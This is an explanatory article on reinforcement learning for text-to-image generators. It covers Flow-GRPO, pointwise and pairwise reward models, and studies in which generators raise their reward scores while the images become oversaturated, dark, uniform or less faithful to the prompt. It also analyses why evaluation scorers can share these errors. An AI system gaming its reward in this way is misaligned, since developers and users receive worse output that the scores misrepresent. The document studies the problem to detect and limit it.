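# Pointwise and pairwise rewards and reward hacking in text-to-image reinforcement learning

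## How is an image generator trained on reward scores?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures with a given caption tend to look like, but not which ones people prefer. They then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, a second model called the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human viewers, who could not look at every picture produced during training. If the generator is optimized strongly enough for these scores, they can keep rising while the pictures become garish, uniform or unfaithful to the prompt, a problem researchers call reward hacking. How often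 this happens seems to depend on the kind of reward model used and on whether it scores pictures one at a time or compares them with each other.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps. Flow matching has the simpler mathematics, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two generators that appear in many of the experiments, both use it. During the original training, the developers mix each training image $x_0$ with a sheet of random noise $x_1$ of the same size:

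$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until it reaches $t=0$.

Nothing in this procedure is random after the starting noise: the same noise and the same prompt always give the same picture. That is a problem for reinforcement learning, which works by trying variations and reinforcing the ones that score well. The standard algorithms also need to know how probable each step was, and a deterministic step has no useful probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding fresh noise at every step. Their sampler moves from one mixture to the next by

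$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;z$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's predicted velocity, $\Delta t$ is the (negative) step in time, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it enters. The formula looks worse than it is. Without the terms in $\sigma_t$ it is the ordinary deterministic step. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ works out to the network's current estimate of the noise in the picture, so the sampler removes a little extra old noise to make room for the new. Liu and colleagues prove that with this correction the mixtures at every value of $t$ have the same overall distribution as before, which means that the randomness by itself does not change what kind of pictures the model makes.

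A scalar $a$ controls the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues found that training was slow at $a=0.1$ and that the benefit of increasing it levelled off at about 0.7. Much larger values degraded the images so much that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

Once the sampling steps are random, generating an image can be treated as a Markov decision process, the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt, the time step and the half-finished image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the probability distribution from which the sampler draws it. Every denoising step earns a reward of zero except the last, when the reward model scores the finished image. A run of ten steps therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show which steps helped.

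Liu and colleagues used 10 steps to generate each image in training, although Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally takes 40. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. It also made the pictures that the reward model scored during training rougher than those a user would later see.

### One training step

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed to train language models. GRPO compares each image's reward with those of other images generated for the same prompt. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

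A step begins with a prompt $c$. The generator produces a group of $G$ images, $x_0^1, \dots, x_0^G$, and keeps a record of the intermediate stages of each. In the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, $G$ was 8 and all eight images started from the same noise, so that they differed only through the noise added along the way. The reward model then gives every finished image a reward $R(x_0^i, c)$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

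$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(x_0^i, c) - \text{mean}\big(\{R(x_0^j, c)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}{\text{std}\big(\{R(x_0^j, c)\}_{j=1}^{G}\big)}$$

$\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of image $i$, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over all $G$ rewards in the group. Suppose a group of four images scores 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. The mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The two better images become more likely and the two worse ones less likely, even if a person would have been happy with all four. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, no matter how close together its raw scores are.

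The last part of the step is the update. For each denoising step $t$ of each image, the algorithm computes a ratio

$$\rho_t^i(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}$$

which compares how probable that step is under the network being adjusted, with parameters $\theta$, and under the network that made the image, with parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Because each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, both probabilities are easy to calculate. The algorithm then changes $\theta$ so as to increase the quantity

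$$\min\Big(\rho_t^i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}\big(\rho_t^i(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

averaged over every denoising step of every image in the group. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, a step from a good image earns nothing more once the network has made it 20% more probable, and a step from a bad image earns nothing more once it is 20% less probable. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch of pictures can move the generator. It does not limit where a thousand batches in the same direction can take it.

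As a further safeguard, training usually includes KL regularization, a penalty on how far the trained model's output distribution moves from that of a reference model, normally the generator before this stage of training.

The advantage has no time index in these formulas because it keeps the same value at every denoising step of an image, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If an image scores well because of its composition, the steps that fixed the composition get the same credit as the steps that only sharpened the texture. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this basic loop as the generic recipe: sample a group of images, score them, normalize the scores within the group, and make a clipped update.

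### What does the scoring?

For some tasks, a fixed rule is enough to compute the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, an object detector counted them and the reward was $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number in the picture and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number in the prompt. A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. Training with rules of this kind raised the model's score on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. No comparable rule exists for whether a picture is attractive or captures a complicated description, so developers use learned reward models for those judgements.

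The choice of reward model can change the result a good deal. In a test reported in *HPSv3++* (2026), two copies of the generator Qwen-Image went through the same Flow-GRPO-based training, except that each had a different reward model. Twelve people compared the resulting pictures on 100 prompts and preferred one copy's pictures 77.5% of the time. The test isolates the effect of the reward model, but the size of the gap deserves some caution because the developers of the newer reward model were comparing it with its predecessor.

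The older family of reward models builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors in a shared space. If the image and text match, their vectors point in similar directions. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on human choices to make HPSv2, which outputs the similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times 100. On their test set, HPSv2 picked the image that people preferred 83.3% of the time, compared with 65.1% for plain CLIP. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* by Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), works in much the same way. According to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the LAION aesthetic predictor uses a few extra layers on top of a frozen CLIP to turn the image's vector into an aesthetic score. It doesn't use the prompt, so a mismatch between the image and the prompt doesn't lower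 the score.

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder can treat a sentence as a bag of words, so that "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" are encoded nearly the same way. Fine-tuning on human preferences did not fix this. They tested several scorers on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order. Two scorers fine-tuned on preferences, PickScore and HPSv2, matched both images and both captions correctly on only 6.8% and 4.0% of the items, while random guessing would give 16.7%.

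The newer family consists of vision-language reward models, which are language models that accept images as input. These models normally produce text, so developers need some way of getting a number out of them. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods into three kinds:

- **A regression head.** Developers add a small network that maps the language model's internal representation to a number. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, did this with the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Their head produces a mean and a spread for each image, so that the training can allow for pairs on which people disagree.
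- **The probability of a "yes".** Lin and colleagues put the prompt into the question "Does this figure show …?", ask for a yes or a no, and take as the score the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". They call the result VQAScore. The method is still in use with its original wording, for example as one component of the alignment metric *DEPICT* (2026).
- **A written score.** The model simply writes a rating. UnifiedReward, which Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, works this way.

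How a score is read out of a reward model affects how finely the model can separate two similar images. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had visible defects and the other had none. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. A fine-tuned model they call ORM, which scores with token probabilities, tied in 149, so a probability is not always a finer measure than a written grade. The CLIP-based HPS never tied, but it gave the defective image the higher score in 94 pairs.

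### Comparisons in training the scorer and in training the generator

People find it hard to score a picture consistently out of ten but much easier to choose between two. The data behind most reward models therefore consists of choices, each recording which of two images for the same prompt a person preferred. Wu and colleagues collected about 798,000 of these choices, Kirstain and colleagues trained on about 584,000, and Ma and colleagues assembled 1.17 million.

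The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every image has a hidden score and that the chance of one beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ for prompt $c$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores that the reward model gives them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. HPSv2 and PickScore use this form directly, and PickScore is also trained on ties, with a target of 50% for each image. HPSv3 uses the same form but averages it over the spread of the two scores.

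Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ appears in the formula. Adding ten points to the score of every image for a prompt would fit the human choices equally well, so a score of 27 means little by itself. This doesn't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group's mean score. The human choices also become less reliable as the images get closer in quality. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

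Some scorers are trained without comparisons between images. The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained by regression on ratings of single images, and VQAScore uses a model trained to answer questions about images.

HPSv2, PickScore and HPSv3 supply pointwise rewards, even though they were trained on pairs of images. Once trained, each scorer takes one image and its prompt and returns one number, without any information about the other candidates. GRPO then compares the images in a group, but only by doing arithmetic on these separate scores.

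With a pairwise reward, the reward model compares images during the generator's training. It receives a prompt and two images from the current group, and outputs which image is better. Wang and colleagues use a vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, for these comparisons and reward each image by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Whether a reward is pointwise or pairwise depends on what the reward model receives as input while the generator is training, not on the data used to train the reward model.

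### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while quality by the intended standard falls. According to Hong and colleagues, the developer wants good pictures but can only measure a proxy, a score that usually goes along with good pictures, and trains on it until higher scores no longer mean better pictures. This can happen without any intention to cheat. If slightly brighter colours raise the score slightly, every update makes bright colours a little more likely, and nothing in the training loop detects when they become too bright for a viewer.

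Three symptoms of reward hacking recur in experiments on image generators. The most visible is oversaturation, where colours become so intense that an ordinary photograph of a street looks like a neon poster. In aesthetic collapse, the images converge on a single degraded look, such as an unnatural darkness, whether the prompt describes a sunny beach or an office. In prompt drift, the images match the prompt less closely, so a request for a bird above a pair of scissors might produce an attractive bird but no scissors.

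What counts as reward hacking depends on the intended standard, and standards differ. Liu and colleagues count a loss of diversity as well as a loss of image quality. When they trained on PickScore without KL regularization, their measures of image quality did not fall, but the outputs converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. This problem would not have been visible to someone looking at one picture at a time.

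Reward hacking is harder to detect than to define, because the intended standard is human judgment and most experiments use other automatic scorers instead. Liu and colleagues evaluated their models with four scorers that were not used in training, including the LAION aesthetic predictor and UnifiedReward. They suspect that the quality scores held up in the run trained on PickScore partly because PickScore and the evaluation scorers measure some of the same things. A scorer that shares the reward model's biases will give higher scores to images that people would consider worse.

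## What goes wrong when CLIP-based scores are maximized?

### Early reports from 2023

Over-optimization appeared in some of the first experiments that trained image generators on CLIP-based scores. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), an early reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts naming one of 45 common animals, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. Over the course of training, the generator went from making naturalistic pictures of animals to making artistic drawings, although the prompts contained only the animal's name.

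The ratings behind the predictor probably explain the change. Black and colleagues describe their version of it as a linear model on CLIP's image vector, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images in those data were mostly artwork. The score has the form

$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$$

where $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for image $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are fixed numbers learned from the ratings. Because $w$ is the same for every picture, a given change in the vector always adds the same amount. If a small move towards the look of a painting adds a tenth of a point to a photograph, the same move adds another tenth to a picture that already looks like a painting. The formula can't express the idea that a little of something is good and a lot of it is bad.

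Rewards other than CLIP-based scores may also cause such a shift in style. In another experiment, Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each picture, and rewarded the generator when the description covered the content of the prompt. The pictures came to match prompts like "a dolphin riding a bike" much better, but nearly all of them also became cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may show animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. They left the study of over-optimization itself to later work.

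Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem faster in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, using a method that is not reinforcement learning, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). Because a CLIP-based scorer is a neural network, DRaFT can calculate how a change in each pixel would alter the score and pass that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This raised the LAION score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO did. On the same 45 animal prompts, the pictures improved at first, then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring image.

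Part of this collapse follows from the training objective and would happen with a perfect scorer. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training looks for the distribution of images $p$ with the highest expected reward for a prompt $c$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[R(x,c)\big] \;\le\; \max_x R(x,c)$$

The two sides are equal only if every image $p$ produces has the highest score. When a single image has the highest score, the best possible generator produces that image every time, even if a thousand others score only 0.001 less. The LAION predictor also does not take the prompt as input, so the same image would score highest for every prompt.

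Clark and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 and PickScore. HPSv2 gave more colourful but less photorealistic pictures, and the style the generator learned from 45 animal prompts carried over to other subjects. In a larger run, they combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. This improved fidelity for some prompts. For example, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, up from less than half the time. But it sometimes filled a picture with detail when the prompt asked for a simple style. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping as remedies, but multiplying the changes in the generator's weights by a factor below one worked best. This moves the generator part of the way back to its original weights.

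These results are dated. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a far weaker generator than current ones, and their evidence of over-optimization consists mainly of example pictures. The colour shift under HPSv2 still shows that maximizing this score can push a generator towards stronger colours without GRPO, since DRaFT uses neither groups of images nor normalized advantages.

### Why the scores fail on extreme images

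A reward model's score can be written as the sum of two parts:

$$R(x,c) = Q(x,c) + e(x,c)$$

Here $Q$ is how good people would find the image for that prompt, and $e$ is the scorer's error. Fitting the scorer to human choices keeps $e$ small for images like the ones annotators compared, but not for other kinds of image. As the generator changes during training, the average reward changes by $\Delta R = \Delta Q + \Delta e$. The training algorithm uses only this sum, so it rewards a gain in error as much as an equal gain in quality. While quality is easy to improve, both may rise together. Later, increasing the error can become an easier way to raise the reward than improving quality.

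Suppose, for example, that annotators only compared pictures with a colour saturation between 30 and 60 out of 100, and usually chose the more colourful one. A scorer fitted to those choices will give higher scores to more colourful pictures, which is correct within that range. Most people would dislike a saturation of 95, but the annotators never saw such a picture, so the scorer's training data doesn't include the point where the preference reverses. Few ordinary pictures are that saturated, so ordinary use of the scorer would rarely reveal the problem, but a generator under training can produce thousands of them.

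An experiment by Clark and colleagues shows how an optimizer finds whatever cue a scorer relies on. They fine-tuned the generator so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures for the prompt "mouse" as "cat". The resulting animals mostly kept the shape of a mouse but had cat-like textures. Changing the fur was enough because the classifier relied heavily on texture, and fine-tuning exploited this weakness without any explicit instruction to do so.

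CLIP-based scorers may misjudge good images as well as strange ones. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference models built on CLIP, or on the related image-and-text model BLIP, give unduly low scores to richly detailed images of high aesthetic value. A strong modern generator produces many such images before any reinforcement learning, so if this finding is right, the scorer ranks them unreliably from the first training step. Ba and colleagues present their own scorers as replacements and report accuracy more than 10% higher, so confirmation from a group without a competing scorer would help.

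### The HPSv2 run

In a more recent experiment, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 generator much stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPSv2 as the only reward. This was a baseline for their own pairwise method, Pref-GRPO, so they had some incentive to show HPSv2's weaknesses. Google's multimodal language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 5,000 training prompts.

Wang and colleagues trained the generator on 64 H20 GPUs, with a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the noise parameter $a$ set to 0.7. During training, it made images in groups of eight, using 25 denoising steps. For testing, they used 30 steps, following FLUX's official settings, and made four images per prompt. Their other experiments share this set-up and differ mainly in the reward.

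The HPSv2 score rose sharply from the start. Around step 160, the pictures began to deteriorate and their colours became oversaturated, but the score kept rising, so the reward curve alone would have given a developer no reason to stop. Wang and colleagues estimated when the decline began by looking at sample pictures, so the step number is approximate, and a different learning rate would presumably change it. The decline came sooner than in their run with UnifiedReward, where the pictures turned dark instead.

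Wang and colleagues think HPSv2 has a mild preference for saturated colours, and that healthy training would have produced moderately brighter pictures. This fits what Clark and colleagues saw with an older generator and a different training method. Two experiments aren't enough to show that every CLIP-based scorer favours strong colours, but they make it unlikely that FLUX.1-dev or GRPO alone was responsible.

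The pictures also matched their prompts less closely. Wang and colleagues measured this with three benchmarks: GenEval, their own UniGenBench, and T2I-CompBench, which tests combinations of colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers. They also ran four automatic scorers of image quality. The results for the untrained generator and the HPSv2-trained one were:

| Measure | Untrained FLUX.1-dev | Trained on HPSv2 |
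|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| UniGenBench, Style | 83.90 | 75.20 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 |

Scores fell on all ten dimensions of UniGenBench. The overall score is their plain average, and the 8.70-point drop in Style accounts for about a third of the decline. Such a drop is roughly what one would expect from a generator that gives every picture the same intense colours, because it will often fail when a prompt asks for a muted watercolour or a faded photograph. The next largest drops were in Layout, from 71.83 to 67.91, and Action, from 62.17 to 58.94, while World knowledge barely fell.

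Results on the other benchmarks are more mixed, and counting is the only skill that clearly got worse on both T2I-CompBench and GenEval. On T2I-CompBench, the HPSv2-trained model improved on colour, shape and texture, but its scores for numbers and for positions in two and three dimensions fell by five to six points. This would make sense if HPSv2 responds to the words in a prompt but not to how they are combined, as its poor results on Winoground suggest. The GenEval results only partly support that explanation. The counting score fell from 71.56 to 62.81, but the colour score also fell, and the position score rose slightly, from 18.50 to 21.00.

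### Why did the quality scores rise?

The scores in the last four rows of the table all rose after HPSv2 training, although a score that detected oversaturation would have fallen. None of these four scorers was used in the training, so they look like an independent check, and someone who saw only those rows would conclude that the pictures had improved. The gains are small. If PickScore's average lead of 0.20 is on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the trained model's picture about 55% of the time.

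It is unclear how badly the scorers failed, because Wang and colleagues don't state which checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator from a particular point in training) they evaluated. If they tested one from before step 160, the pictures may have become more attractive while matching their prompts less well, and the quality scores could be right. If they tested a later one, the scorers gave higher marks to visibly damaged pictures. A later checkpoint seems more likely, because Wang and colleagues describe the HPSv2-trained pictures in their main comparison as oversaturated, and the large fall in Style also suggests a strong shift in appearance. But they don't directly connect those pictures with the scores in the table.

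Shared errors would explain a failure of this kind. Suppose that a scorer not used in training gives the score $H = Q + e_H$. When the generator changes, this score changes by

$$\Delta H = \Delta Q + \Delta e_H$$

If $e_H$ is unrelated to the errors of the training reward, exploiting those errors should leave it unchanged on average, and $H$ will fall along with quality. But if both scorers overrate saturated colours, $e_H$ also rises during training. Quality could then fall by 0.5 while $e_H$ rises by 0.6, so $H$ would rise by 0.1 even though the images got worse. Adding more scorers with the same error doesn't help, because agreement among four of them may be little better as evidence than a single score.

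Scorers can share errors because of their training data or how they were built. If the HPSv2 and PickScore data both contained few extremely saturated images, neither scorer could learn that people dislike them. If annotators in both datasets also usually picked the more colourful of two ordinary pictures, both scorers will extrapolate that preference to extreme saturation. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor all start from CLIP, and ImageReward, which is also trained on human preferences, starts from BLIP, so the flaw that Ba and colleagues describe could affect all four. Because that flaw leads to low scores for detailed images, it is evidence that these models can share errors, but not that they all give garish images high scores.

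When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore and tested it with HPSv2, the improvement carried over fairly well. They treated this as evidence of generalization, and it may be, but both scores would also rise if the two scorers shared a bias. Comparing the scores can't distinguish a shared bias from a real improvement in the pictures.

Of the four, only UnifiedReward is a vision-language reward model. Its score also rose, by 0.05, so using a different kind of model did not reveal the damage in this case.

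### What does UniGenBench measure?

UniGenBench avoids part of this problem by checking narrower requirements. It has 600 prompts covering five themes, including design and film. Wang and colleagues divide prompt fidelity into ten main dimensions and 27 smaller ones. Each prompt has one to five test points, such as whether both balloons in a picture are red or whether a character has the expression the prompt describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and a description of what each test point requires.

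The same model acts as the judge. It receives the image, the prompt and the descriptions, and returns a yes or no for each test point with a written reason. The score for a type of test point $k$ is the share that the generator passes:

$$S_k = \frac{\text{number of test points of type } k \text{ answered yes}}{\text{number of test points of type } k}$$

The judge examines 2,400 images per generator, four for each of 600 prompts. An attractive image gets no extra credit if an object is missing, so it is harder to score well on the benchmark through colour and texture alone.

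To find out whether the judge could be trusted, Wang and colleagues collected 400 cases, 40 for each main dimension, and asked five people to answer the same yes/no questions. Gemini agreed with the majority of the five in 83% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66. The two figures together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time:

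$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.66$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The five people agreed with each other 92% of the time, so the judge is useful but noticeably less reliable than a person. It did best on Style, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.76, which is reassuring because Style fell the most under HPSv2. The figures for single dimensions are less certain because, with 40 cases, an accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also report accuracies of 0.79 and 0.84 for some dimensions, which 40 single yes/no answers can't produce, so their calculation must include a step they don't describe.

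Random mistakes by the judge would not create the drop from 61.30 to 58.77. If the judge gives the wrong answer at random with probability $q$, a true pass rate $p$ appears as

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)\,q = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

With $q = 0.17$, every true difference between two generators shrinks to 66% of its size, so the real decline in prompt fidelity would be about 3.8 points instead of the measured 2.5. Mistakes that depend on how a picture looks are more worrying. Gemini might, for example, recognize objects less reliably in heavily saturated pictures and count them as missing. The human validation can't rule this out because it used images from generators of varying strength, not specifically from over-optimized ones. Scores also declined on GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which use different scoring methods, so judge errors are less likely to explain the whole result.

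A larger limitation is that UniGenBench measures little besides prompt fidelity. If a prompt asks for two red balloons, a picture of them passes whether the red is natural or glaring, unless the prompt also asks for a particular style. Scores can therefore rise while the pictures get worse. This seems to have happened in two of Wang and colleagues' other runs, one with UnifiedReward and one with HPSv2 combined with CLIP. Both scored above the untrained generator, even though Wang and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in the pictures. The damage in the run with HPSv2 alone showed up on UniGenBench because those pictures also followed their prompts less closely.

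### What do human ratings and diversity measures add?

People can notice defects that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. A suitable test would show them pictures from the trained and untrained generators for the same prompts, and ask separately which is more attractive, more natural and closer to the prompt. A single overall question would mix a gain in sharpness with a loss of realism. Wang and colleagues had people check their benchmark's judge, but did not report human ratings of image quality for the HPSv2 run. The twelve-person test in *HPSv3++* compared two trained generators with each other, so it couldn't show whether either had become worse than the untrained one.

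Human raters who compare only one pair of images at a time can miss repetition across a model's outputs. HPSv2 was trained on such comparisons. A rater may prefer the brighter of two sunsets but tire of that look after seeing it in fifty images, including rainy streets. Showing raters whole sets of images, generated from many prompts and several random seeds, gives them a chance to notice when all the images have the same colours.

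A diversity measure does part of this job automatically. One common approach is to generate $n$ images for a prompt from different starting noise, turn each into a vector $f(x_i)$ with a separate image network, and average the differences:

$$D(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

The value is zero if all the vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as the images become less alike. It would be close to zero for the near-identical animals in the DRaFT experiment and for the outputs of the PickScore run without KL regularization in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

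Diversity can stay high even when every image is oversaturated, as long as the images show different things. A direct colour measurement would be more useful for detecting oversaturation, such as comparing the average saturation of images generated from the same prompts before and after training. This takes very little compute and no preference model. People would only need to judge how much of an increase is too much.

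## Do vision-language reward models avoid these failures?

Vision-language reward models do not prevent reward hacking, but in some training runs they did less damage to prompt fidelity than CLIP-based scorers. In the most direct comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated their HPSv2 experiment on FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward as the only reward.

### Darker pictures, better prompt fidelity

The UnifiedReward score rose throughout this run, while the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The drift came later and was less abrupt than the oversaturation under HPSv2, but it was again not visible in the reward curve.

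Unlike the HPSv2-trained model, this one followed its prompts better than the untrained FLUX.1-dev. Its overall UniGenBench score rose from 61.30 to 63.62, with gains on all ten dimensions. The largest gain, from 47.04 to 52.32, was in Compound, which tests whether a picture combines several concepts coherently. Attribute rose from 67.84 to 71.55 and Relationship from 67.26 to 70.42. Scores also rose on the other two benchmarks, from 62.92 to 67.28 on GenEval and from 48.17 to 50.20 on T2I-CompBench. The largest gain on GenEval, from 42.25 to 49.50, was in giving each object its own attributes, such as a red cup beside a blue plate.

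This run was a success only for a developer who wanted the right objects in the right places and didn't mind if the pictures looked unnatural. Even the Style score rose, from 83.90 to 86.10, perhaps because a picture can be too dark and still be recognizable as a watercolour.

Three scorers not used in training also rated the new pictures higher. PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.88, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.38 and the LAION aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.31, and each gain was larger than the one under HPSv2. The gains may reflect real improvements in content that outweighed the darkness, or the scorers may not penalize dark pictures. It is again unclear which checkpoint Wang and colleagues evaluated.

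Wang and colleagues conclude that UnifiedReward tends to score the dark style higher. The training run alone can't show whether it rewards darkness itself or something that often comes with it, such as dramatic lighting. A direct test would take pictures made by the generator before reinforcement learning, darken each one in small steps and score every version. If the scores rose as the pictures got darker, UnifiedReward would have the bias regardless of how the generator was trained.

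### Three rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues compared different kinds of reward on Janus-Pro, a generator that produces a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, instead of removing noise. Each of their single-reward runs used one of the following:

- HPS, the CLIP-based preference scorer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt.
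- ORM, the fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt.

They trained the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps. With HPS, they plotted only the first 1,200 steps for the smaller model because its scores began to collapse soon after. During training, they tracked eight scorers, including UnifiedReward and DeQA, an image-quality scorer built on a language model.

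Training on a reward mostly improved its own score and the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and LAION aesthetic scores, but the Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward, but the HPS, LAION and DeQA scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

The pictures changed in ways that fit these numbers. The HPS-trained model made vivid backgrounds and striking, often oversaturated colours, and placed objects less accurately. The models trained on Grounding DINO and ORM made simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Hong and colleagues found these pictures less varied and less realistic. A plain, central object is easy for a detector to find and for a vision-language model to recognize, so a generator can raise either score by leaving out everything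 else.

Under every reward, the generator produced pictures with structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues treat these artifacts as a universal form of reward hacking, in which the generator raises its reward without learning to draw coherent shapes.

Their evidence that the rewards failed to remove artifacts is stronger than their evidence that the rewards created them. A detector they built for such defects found no meaningful improvement during training, but the same result would be expected if the untrained Janus-Pro already drew bent rackets. Their main set of example pictures compares the single-reward models with models that also trained against this detector, not with the untrained generator. Reward hacking, as defined here, requires quality to fall, so a defect that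 merely persists doesn't qualify.

Results on outside benchmarks also complicate the picture. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how consistent each picture was with its prompt, how realistic it was and how attractive it was:

| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
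| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| 1B, ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| 7B, ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |

All three rewards improved the 1B model on every measure. The model started from such a low level that even a flawed reward could improve its pictures on average. The 7B model had less room for easy gains, and HPS raised its aesthetic quality but lowered its realism and consistency, as one would expect from reward hacking. Only ORM improved all three measures at both sizes.

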